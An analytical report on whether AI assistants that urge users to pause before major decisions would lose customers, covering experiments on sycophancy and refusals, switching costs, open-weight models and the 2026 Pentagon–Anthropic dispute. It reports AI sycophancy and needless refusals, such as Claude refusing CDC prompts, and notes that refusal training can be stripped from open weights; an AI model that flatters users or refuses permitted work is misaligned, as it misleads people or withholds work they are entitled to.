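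If flattery reliably won customers, competing companies would probably have added more of it. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for such a trend by sending the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but the imbalance had not grown since 2024. It fell by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year, a change indistinguishable from zero. This is evidence against the prediction that competition will make assistants increasingly sycophantic, though it is less informative about how readily they comply.

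Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already provide about as much flattery as users want. They do not conclude that people dislike it. Their experiment did not include a chatbot less sycophantic than the baseline, so it can't show whether people would avoid one that challenged them more than current assistants do.

### Accuracy and approval

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model: a baseline with no special instructions, an "objective" version that put accuracy before agreement, and two sycophantic versions, one soft and one hard. The objective version was meant to stay respectful and to disagree only when it had grounds.

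The objective version was by far the most reliable under pressure. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, it ended with the right one 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the hard-sycophantic version. On ordinary knowledge questions without pushback, all four versions scored about the same.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policies with one of the versions: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version 3.66 on average for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version. The objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures.

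People's general opinions about AI would not have predicted these low ratings. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people most often said they wanted AI to be truthful. Participants in Naveed and Fain's own study may not have been rejecting truthfulness, however. The instructions changed the assistant's warmth as well as its readiness to disagree, so the ratings could reflect its manner more than its objections.

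Participants ended 13.9% of discussions with the objective version less confident in their opinion than they began, compared with 3.6% for the baseline, although the overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests. A designer of pause prompts would count a loss of unfounded confidence as a success, but losing confidence may also be part of what people disliked.

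Even so, participants did not cut these conversations short. They averaged 3.57 exchanges per topic with the objective version and 3.38 with the baseline, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and neither the length of the conversations nor the quality of the finished emails differed significantly. Using a tactful, flattering version therefore did no harm that these users could see in their work, which would make it hard for them to learn to prefer the more candid one.

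### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once one looks at what each group of researchers compared.

| Experiment | Less agreeable assistant | More agreeable assistant | Did people prefer the more agreeable one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Treated the user's conduct as unjustified | About as agreeable as commercial products | Yes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice of three | Neutral, or looked for flaws | Agreed with and supported the user | Yes |
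| Naveed and Fain, first comparison | Put accuracy before agreement | Ordinary model | Yes |
| Naveed and Fain, second comparison | Ordinary model | Validated the user's views | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Similar to commercial products | Built confidence in the user's leaning | No, perhaps slightly less |

In each of the first three rows, the less agreeable assistant was also less agreeable than a typical commercial product. This includes the neutral assistant in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, because they used a second step to remove the affirming language that the model produced by default. The last two rows compare an ordinary assistant with a more flattering one. People seem to like agreement up to about the level that companies now provide, and to gain little from more.

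People give lower ratings to assistants that are less agreeable than current ones. This is fairly discouraging for pause prompts, which would make an assistant less agreeable. More encouragingly, a rival probably can't attract many users by flattering them more than assistants already do.

The subject of the conversation may also matter. People have more of their self-image at stake when they ask whether they wronged a friend than when they estimate a tax bill, where they mostly want the right number. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people were keener to consult the AI on tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones. They also acknowledge that flattery might have stronger effects where people's identity is involved. A chief executive deciding whether to halt a project wants the right answer and also has their self-image at stake.

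The studies also measured demand differently. Cheng and colleagues asked for a rating after people had seen only one kind of assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues had people compare three, which makes differences more noticeable. Only Conlon and Schwardmann attached a consequence to the answer, and it was slight. About fifteen of their participants would have had a choice put into effect, and it would have affected only a conversation of a few minutes. The incentive justifies giving their result some extra weight, but incentives probably explain less of the disagreement than the choice of comparison does.

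### How people react to refusals

In a study of refusals, *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people evaluate prepared answers to requests that could be innocent or malicious, such as one for classic jokes. Each participant was given a motive to imagine. Flat refusals reduced satisfaction and willingness to use the model again the most. Refusals that gave a reason or suggested a safer topic did somewhat less harm, and partial compliance, meaning a general answer without usable details, did less than half as much harm as a flat refusal. The imagined motive hardly mattered, and people given a malicious one also preferred full compliance.

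A developer of pause prompts could not honestly copy partial compliance, which works partly because the assistant seems cooperative and doesn't say that it left anything out. Forethought, by contrast, wants an assistant to be open about the concerns it raises.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined how the number of refusals affects people. Each of the 599 participants rated eighteen exchanges containing correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, two or four refusals. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones. Unexplained refusals scored only about 1.2 on a five-point scale.

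Explaining refusals helped when they were rare. An explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 among people who saw two, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 among people who saw four, a difference that could be due to chance. Two explained refusals also lowered satisfaction with the whole session only slightly, to an average of 3.21 across all eighteen answers, compared with 3.38 for people who saw no refusals. This gives some support to the idea that users will tolerate a rare objection if it comes with a reason. People with a strong need for definite answers were harsher on the assistants that refused.

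Both experiments probably overstate how much people would dislike pause prompts. Neither tested an assistant that raised a concern and then did the whole task, which Zheng and colleagues' definitions would count as full compliance with an objection attached. But a pause prompt could hurt people in a way that these refusals did not, by casting doubt on their judgment. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the assistant admitted that it lacked an answer, which reflects badly on the assistant instead.

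### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many people saw GPT-4o as a warm and supportive companion, although an earlier update had made it so flattering that it provoked a public backlash. Users protested its removal on X under the hashtag #Keep4o.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13% described depending on it for work. Some users complained about GPT-5's manner. One didn't care whether it was smarter, because "a lot of smart people are assholes". Another accused it of deflecting blame, ignoring users' emotions and "even daring to make demands".

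Very few of the users who objected to losing GPT-4o wrote about moving to another supplier. In Hirschman's terms, they used voice (complaining) rather than exit (leaving). Lai attributes this to users seeing their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model. One user, who had named theirs Rui, wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." No competitor could offer Rui, so the only way to get him back was to put pressure on OpenAI. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

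Counting the users who left would have missed almost all of this pressure. Part of the anger was about having no say. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52%) framed the complaint as a matter of users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Lai treats this difference as only suggestive because there were so few posts, but it fits the general finding that people resist changes more when someone imposes them.

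It is hard to tell from the protest how people react to being challenged, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. Some users complained that it was less creative or less reliable. The posts came from only 381 accounts. The hashtag also selected for people who wanted to stay, since someone who had moved to Gemini had little reason to demand that GPT-4o be kept.

### From ChatGPT to Claude

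In early 2026, some consumers left OpenAI for Anthropic, a supplier with more limits. At the end of February, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, just after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over usage restrictions. Critics of the deal urged people to delete ChatGPT, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US free app chart.

News reports of the boycott repeated a figure from Sensor Tower, a market intelligence firm, which estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. Nearly four times as many people therefore removed the app on Saturday as on Friday. The percentage doesn't show how many people that was, and someone who removes the app may keep their account, go on using the website, or reinstall the app a week later. Conlon and Schwardmann cite 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users in 2026, so even a large one-day jump could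 be a very small share of users.

The episode shows that consumers sometimes reward a company for keeping to its rules, and that they don't look only for agreeableness. But Anthropic's restrictions applied to the Pentagon and didn't affect someone who switched to Claude to plan meals or write code. People may well admire an assistant that would urge a general to reconsider and still resent being urged to reconsider their own decisions.

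A good reputation could help a supplier keep its pause prompts. If its principles attract some customers, it can more easily bear losing others who find the prompts irritating. That would work less well for prompts aimed at large institutions, since one such customer may bring in as much revenue as many thousands of subscribers.

### Measuring departures directly

None of these studies counted people who left an assistant because it had urged them to pause. In the experiments, the less agreeable assistants argued with people or judged them throughout a conversation, which a pause prompt does not do. The decisions were mostly small or already made. Participants also had no second assistant open, so the researchers could not see whether an unwelcome answer would have made them switch.

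A supplier could find out by adding pause prompts for a random half of the users who agreed to take part in a trial. After some months, the difference in cancellations between the two halves would show how many customers the prompts drive away. The supplier would also have to compare how often each half still brought it serious decisions, since some users would take only those elsewhere. That difference would give a rough idea of how many decisions the prompts drive away, which could be much larger than the number of customers lost.

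## How much does it cost to switch, run an open model or commission a custom one?

A person or organization tired of being urged to pause has to weigh that annoyance against the cost of switching and what they would lose each year by using a less suitable model. Both vary enormously. A student can open a rival's website in seconds, while the US government gave the Pentagon six months to replace Claude.

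### Individuals who try a competitor

About four in five American users of AI assistants have tried more than one. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 of these users in June 2026 and weighted their answers to match the AI-using public. In the month before the survey, 86% had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Gemini, so at least 63% had used both.

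Fewer people rely on several assistants. When Zou, who works at the firm Profound, asked which assistant people mainly used for each of six kinds of task, about 43% named at least two. But people can take one awkward question to another assistant without regularly using several, so the four in five who have tried a second assistant are probably the better guide.

A second assistant is also cheap. Only 32% of ChatGPT's users and 18% of Gemini's are on a paid plan, including plans that an employer or school pays for. Everyone else can add another free account, and a second subscription usually costs around $20 a month.

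*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found even more use of multiple assistants among people recruited mainly through technology forums. Of 170 active users, 82% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months and 53% had used at least three. The paper concludes that switching costs are negligible. That seems right for switching to ask a single question, but the number of assistants people use doesn't show how hard it would be for them to give up their main one.

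People who switch would mostly miss the assistant's knowledge of them. One participant interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) used several models but stayed with Gemini for hobbies because teaching a new one would take too much effort: "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds". *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) likewise lists chat history, and the personalisation built on it, among the things that are hard to move between suppliers.

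This obstacle is shrinking, as Anthropic and Google both let new users import what another assistant remembers about them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that most people stay with a service because moving records, settings and payments is a hassle, and that AI agents can do this work for them. The only lock-in left would then come from context that users cannot export and other people's refusal to move. An imported summary can include the birds, but it leaves out much of the detail from two years of conversation.

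But the missing history can appeal to a user with an awkward question. An assistant that has followed a business plan for months may remember that the user once thought the plan too risky, while a new one has only the version of events that the user pastes in. The new assistant's advice will probably be worse, but the user may feel understood.

### Firms and states that change supplier

The most detailed evidence on firms comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of APIs, the interfaces through which a firm's software sends requests to a model. In records from Microsoft's cloud service Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Even then, most firms using several models put over 90% of their usage on one. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that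 firms were experimenting with other models more than depending on them.

These figures count models rather than suppliers. OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure at the time, so a firm that used two versions of GPT counted as multi-homing. A firm that used GPT on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud might not have been counted, so the figures are little help in estimating how many firms could quickly take a question to a rival of their usual supplier.

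Engineers tailor instructions and software to one model, so they have to test everything again when the firm switches to another. Security staff must approve the new supplier, lawyers must agree terms for handling data, and the existing contract may commit the firm to a year's spending. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that suppliers increasingly store the assistant's memory and a searchable copy of the firm's documents, which are expensive to move. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data, make it easier to replace the model, but products that follow the protocol still differ in how they handle things like logins and model selection.

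Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm has built 40 internal tools on one model, and that moving each would take an engineer two weeks at $3,000 a week. The move would cost $240,000 before legal fees. That cost does little to protect a supplier that wants to keep its pause prompts, because most of the tools sort invoices or answer customers' questions about deliveries and would never produce such a prompt. The firm can leave all 40 where they are and buy its directors a different chat assistant for a few hundred dollars a year each.

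So integration mostly protects a supplier's revenue, and does much less to keep firms bringing important decisions to an assistant that might question them. The exception is when a firm has given its main assistant access to its files, accounts and calendars, because directors would have to gather the background themselves before asking a different one, and some wouldn't bother.

Firms can also set up their systems so that switching models takes little work. OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, offers hundreds of them through one interface, so a developer can switch by changing a setting. It generally charges a fee of about 5%. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all now sell Claude alongside other models, so their cloud customers may be able to add a supplier under an existing contract and security approval.

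OpenRouter's customers switch models quickly when a better one appears. Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten most used models in December 2025 had existed that February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025. But some of this switching was between models from the same supplier. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, and use of the other leading models hardly changed.

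Demirer and colleagues also estimated that when several companies host the same open-weight model, a 1% higher price at one host is associated with its customers using about 1.1% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that suppliers count to measure usage. This is a mild response, given that the model is identical and moving is easy. The estimate may even overstate how much customers themselves respond to price, because OpenRouter's software picks the host for some of them. An irritating message is different from a higher price, but people who overlook one small disadvantage of a service may well overlook another.

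A government office with ordinary internet access faces much the same costs as a firm. On classified networks, officials can use only the models already approved and installed there. Adding one can take months, and staff can't paste secret material into a website in the meantime. This makes it much harder to take a single question to another model.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A principal who runs an open-weight model to avoid suppliers altogether gets a model somewhat behind the best. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach the open model's score on a general index of ability, then counting the days since the closed model's release.

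On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so someone who moved to Kimi in December would have had roughly what the best public assistant offered on 1 September. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

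Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a larger gap in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

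The estimates differ partly because they cover different models. Epoch AI published its comparison on 16 October, before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Kimi was 64 days behind on its release date by Raschka's measure, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open model came out. Any such estimate depends on whether it is made just before or just after a major release.

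How far open models lag also depends on the skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the April 2026 models GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview as among the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. An open model that hadn't matched them by October was at least six months behind, even if it scored only two points lower. When AISI tested slightly older open models in the summer, it found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

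Epoch AI estimated that the gap in general ability averaged four months between January and May 2026, close to Raschka's figure for Kimi. The choice of tests can matter more than the difference between those two figures. *How far behind are open models?*, which drew on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are.

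None of these benchmarks tests advice on major decisions. Epoch AI came a little closer when it gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles and designing experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best closed models did well on clearly specified tasks but fell short on those that needed broader judgment. Open models struggled even with the clearly specified ones. A chief executive who chose an open model as an adviser might therefore get worse advice than a three-month lag would lead them to expect.

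The executive might not notice that a new adviser is weaker. Its user never sees the objection that a better one would have raised, so a weaker adviser can be as hard to detect as the flattering one in Naveed and Fain's email task. When principals decide whether to switch, they count only the loss of quality they expect.

### Why do so many customers still pay for closed models?

Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, yet accounted for only 25% to 45% of the tokens on OpenRouter during 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites similar data for May to September 2025, when closed models had about 80% of the tokens at an average price of $1.86 per million, against $0.23 for open ones. It concludes that customers pay more for closed models to get reliability and integration, and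 to avoid the cost of migration.

Migration costs are unusually low on OpenRouter, so they can't fully explain why customers there turned down open models at a discount of about 90%. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in ability, or that customers may value open models less because of weaker reputations, privacy concerns or poorer support. In either case, these customers kept something they valued more than the discount. A few pause prompts a year seem unlikely to outweigh it, unless the prompts bother customers much more than a high bill does.

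Customers who move to open models tend to have less at stake in each request. *State of AI* (2026), which examined 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage, found that closed models kept the high-value work while open models dominated cheap, high-volume tasks. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* similarly finds, in theory, that low-value users adopt the cheap open model and high-value users stay with the premium one. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread mainly through repetitive automation. An assistant would rarely have reason to urge a pause in such work.

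This slightly weakens the argument that pause prompts fail because users can leave, since the people facing the most important decisions also gain the most from the best model. But the possibility of losing customers can still put pressure on a supplier, as it seems to have done with prices. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* cites industry reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek's low prices have anchored what its domestic competitors charge since early 2025, even for customers who never switched.

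### The cost of running an open model

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, as Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports. The memory it needs follows from simple arithmetic:

memory in terabytes = parameters in trillions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The weights take up 1.5 terabytes at four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, and 3 terabytes at eight bits. A gaming computer's graphics card typically has less than a fiftieth of the memory needed to hold the four-bit version. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has a little over 2 terabytes, enough for the four-bit version and some working memory. The eight-bit version needs two such servers.

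A firm that rents one of these servers at an assumed $5 per chip per hour pays $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year. Paying the engineers who keep it running could easily double that.

Buying the same model by the token is much cheaper for most organisations. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens the customer sends and $10 per million the model produces, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). If the customer sends three-quarters of the tokens, the average is $4 per million. An office of 1,000 people, each using 50,000 tokens a day for 250 working days, would then spend $50,000 a year. Even without counting the cost of engineers, the rented server would become cheaper only above about 240 million tokens a day, nearly five times what this office uses on a working day.

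Kimi costs the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, so the best open model of late 2026 doesn't offer the 90% discount of 2025. Older and smaller open models can still be very cheap. AISI estimated that one long cybersecurity test cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far in the test.

A firm that doesn't want to send its secrets to Moonshot can use an open model hosted by another company, without buying chips. Any company with enough hardware can host an open model, and Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 hosts for some of them. Running the model in-house makes sense mainly for organisations that can't let data out at all, such as an intelligence agency or a bank with strict rules.

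Individuals can run smaller models at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. A suitable computer costs a few thousand dollars, and after that the owner pays only for electricity.

Privacy may be a stronger reason than pause prompts to run an open model. In hypothetical choices between subscriptions, Zou's respondents would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, and $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. AISI notes that people can host an open model privately, without sending data back to its developer, and that the developer can't later change or withdraw it. Some principals will therefore take their most sensitive decisions to an open model without thinking about pause prompts, and lose any their old assistant would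 have given.

An open model starts with whatever character its developer trained into it, though the user can change it. At first, the model isn't necessarily compliant, and might even question its user more than the closed model did.

### Commissioning or training a custom model

The cheapest way to customise an assistant is to use the options its current supplier offers. Turning off pause prompts in the system prompt takes perhaps an hour and leaves the model as capable as before. Some suppliers will also fine-tune a closed model on a customer's examples, but they keep the weights, so they can still apply their usage policies and reject examples they object to.

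A model built for one customer costs far more. When OpenAI began offering custom models in late 2023, it quoted a starting price of $2 million to $3 million and a wait of several months. Prices have surely changed since, but custom models remain a service for large organisations.

Governments have already obtained models with customized behavior. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, and said that they refused less when working with classified information. This has a legitimate purpose, since a model that refuses to handle secret documents is of little use to an intelligence analyst, and fewer refusals don't imply fewer prompts to pause. But the example shows that a supplier known for its principles will adjust an assistant's behavior for an important customer.

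A firm or state that doesn't want to involve a supplier can retrain an open model itself. AISI warns that people with access to a model's weights can often easily reverse the training that made it decline harmful requests. Further training can also remove other cautious behaviour.

Retraining can change what a model will say. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, avoided or gave the official line on subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the status of Taiwan. In February 2025, about four weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the AI search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version it had trained further to answer questions on these subjects directly. Perplexity said its version did about as well as the original on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

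Perplexity used retraining to make a model more candid, and a company could likewise train an assistant to question its executives more. The case is limited evidence about pause prompts because Perplexity changed answers on a defined list of subjects, whereas a habit of questioning decisions can show up in any conversation. Perplexity also had its own AI engineers, which most firms and many ministries do not. Still, the case suggests that a capable organisation can change one aspect of a model's behaviour within weeks and without obvious damage to the rest.

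A retrained model also ages. Let *g* be the open model's lag when its weights come out, *d* the time that retraining takes, and *R* the time between one retrained version and the next. If the lag grows by a day each day, then

average lag = *g* + *d* + *R*/2

For Kimi, *g* was about two months. If retraining takes one month and the organisation repeats it every six months, the lag runs from three months just after an update to nine months just before the next, and averages six. Retraining more often shortens the lag but requires a permanent team.

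Ordering a custom model also means telling other people about it. A leader who wants an assistant that never questions them has to say so to engineers, lawyers and purchasing staff. Some of them may ask why, and the order leaves a written record. A line in a system prompt or a second account on a phone attracts much less attention. The risk of exposure may deter an elected minister more than a founder who controls the company, and it won't deter anyone who can present the request as a matter of speed or security.

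The table below gives rough figures for each route. The hardware figures use the assumed prices above, and the figures for firms and states will vary a good deal with how deeply they have built AI into their work.

| Route | Cost | Delay | Loss of quality | Realistic for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question to a second assistant | Nothing, or about $20 a month | Minutes | Little, apart from missing history | Almost anyone outside a classified network |
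| Full move to a competitor | Little for a person; often hundreds of thousands of dollars for a firm | Hours for a person; weeks or months for a firm or state | Small if the rival is as good | Individuals and firms with few integrations; states with time to prepare |
| Open model on someone else's servers | About $4 per million tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, less for weaker models | Hours or days | About three months behind, perhaps more for advice | Individuals with some technical skill and most firms |
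| Open model on one's own computer | A few thousand dollars | A day or so | Up to a year behind | Enthusiasts and people with strong privacy concerns |
| Large open model on one's own or rented servers | $350,000 a year or more, plus staff | Weeks or months | Three to six months behind | Large firms and states |
| System prompt or settings | Almost nothing | Minutes | None | Firms, states and individuals whose supplier allows it |
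| Custom model from a supplier | Millions of dollars | Months | Small at first | States and the largest firms |
| Open model retrained in-house | A specialist team and computing power, on top of running costs | Weeks for an experienced team | About three to nine months behind | AI companies, other large technology firms and well-resourced states |

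## What happened when the Pentagon replaced Claude?

In 2026 the US Department of Defense stopped using Claude because Anthropic would not lift two usage restrictions. This is probably the best-documented case of a very powerful principal leaving an AI supplier over the supplier's rules, mainly because the dispute went to court. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard one of the two lawsuits and set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

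### An assistant the Pentagon liked

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers. Ordinary Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that monitor for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. According to Lin's order, Claude Gov's safeguards only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't see. They couldn't interrupt the model. The Pentagon's usage policy was also looser than the ordinary one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

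Those two bans existed only in the contract. Nothing in the software enforced them, and Anthropic could neither read the Pentagon's prompts nor shut down a model the Pentagon had installed. So the dispute had little to do with how Claude answered prompts. Refusals did cause a problem elsewhere in government in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin saw no evidence that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

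The Pentagon seemed keen to keep Claude. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic said that, outside the negotiations over restrictions, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. The Pentagon therefore expected to lose something when it replaced Claude.

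### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

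Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible, which existing laws were not written to address. He also said that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He told the Pentagon that these proposals came from knowing how the models fail and were not meant to second-guess how it ran its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

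Officials objected to the bans partly on practical grounds. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official said it was often unclear what would count as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon. The official called it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic, or to have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. The contract couldn't make Claude block anything, so the second objection seems to fit Claude's training better than the contract.

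Semafor published a different criticism, that Anthropic's predicament was "a self-inflicted wound". On this view, a contract for all lawful uses would have ruled out domestic surveillance anyway, because the law already forbids the Pentagon to carry it out. And Anthropic could have stated its objection to autonomous weapons, that the technology wasn't ready, in something like a user manual. The point about weapons is fair, but the point about surveillance doesn't answer Amodei, who was concerned about what the law fails to cover.

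The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, which had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for its unclassified work. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that one of the three, which a source identified as xAI, had accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification. The other two were still negotiating. One official admitted that the dispute with Anthropic also helped show the other companies what the Pentagon expected of them. A public dispute with one supplier can therefore change what others offer, even if the customer never switches.

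### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the undisputed account in Lin's order, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them and who would never hold a veto over it. This closely resembles the general argument that pause prompts fail because users can switch to another assistant.

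Hegseth then threatened that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with any other agency or with anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Alternatively, the government might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Unlike an ordinary customer, who can complain or leave, a government can also punish a supplier or force it to keep supplying.

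On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, though agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period. Hegseth then banned companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

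Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon apparently still hoped to keep Anthropic as a supplier.

### OpenAI's deal

Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to put ChatGPT on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Semafor, Altman wrote that the Pentagon "reflects" these prohibitions "in law and policy, and we put them into our agreement".

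If this was right, the Pentagon had dropped one supplier over two limits and hired another with much the same limits. Amodei disagreed in an internal memo, which Lin's order quotes from a press report. He called the safeguards in the deal "safety theater" and much of the messaging about it "straight up lies", but later apologised for the memo. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to amend its agreement, and that Altman admitted the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

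The difference may lie in who decides what the limits mean. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael objected to terms that would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law". Altman described OpenAI's limits as restating law and policy, which the government can interpret and perhaps change. Anthropic's bans would have stayed in force even if the law became more permissive. The Pentagon seems to have been willing to accept written limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons as long as a supplier didn't have the final say.

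OpenAI also relied on its models' own behaviour. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that OpenAI was comfortable accepting "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil because it had built so many safeguards into the models. Semafor's critic thought Anthropic could have done the same, as the Pentagon didn't seem to mind such safeguards. This is mildly encouraging for pause prompts, which a developer would also build into a model. But a customer may accept a built-in safeguard only because it hasn't yet interfered with their work.

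### Did Anthropic try to join the chain of command?

The Pentagon presented the dispute as one about authority. In the statement O'Brien and Toropin quote, it said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical capability. This argument has some merit, because commanders, unlike a software company, answer to elected leaders. An officer who has to wonder mid-operation whether a contract allows the next step has a real problem, and the supplier won't bear the consequences of a delay.

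Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made a similar case after Lin ruled for Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he complained that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises "when a mission-critical AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses". He accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business.

Amodei replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use "and not operational decision-making". A ban on a whole category, agreed in advance, does leave commanders in charge of everything else. Suppliers of other products also set limits on what their equipment is for. The analogy is imperfect because a fighter jet's manual describes what the jet can safely do, while the ban on mass surveillance rested partly on a judgment about what a democracy should do.

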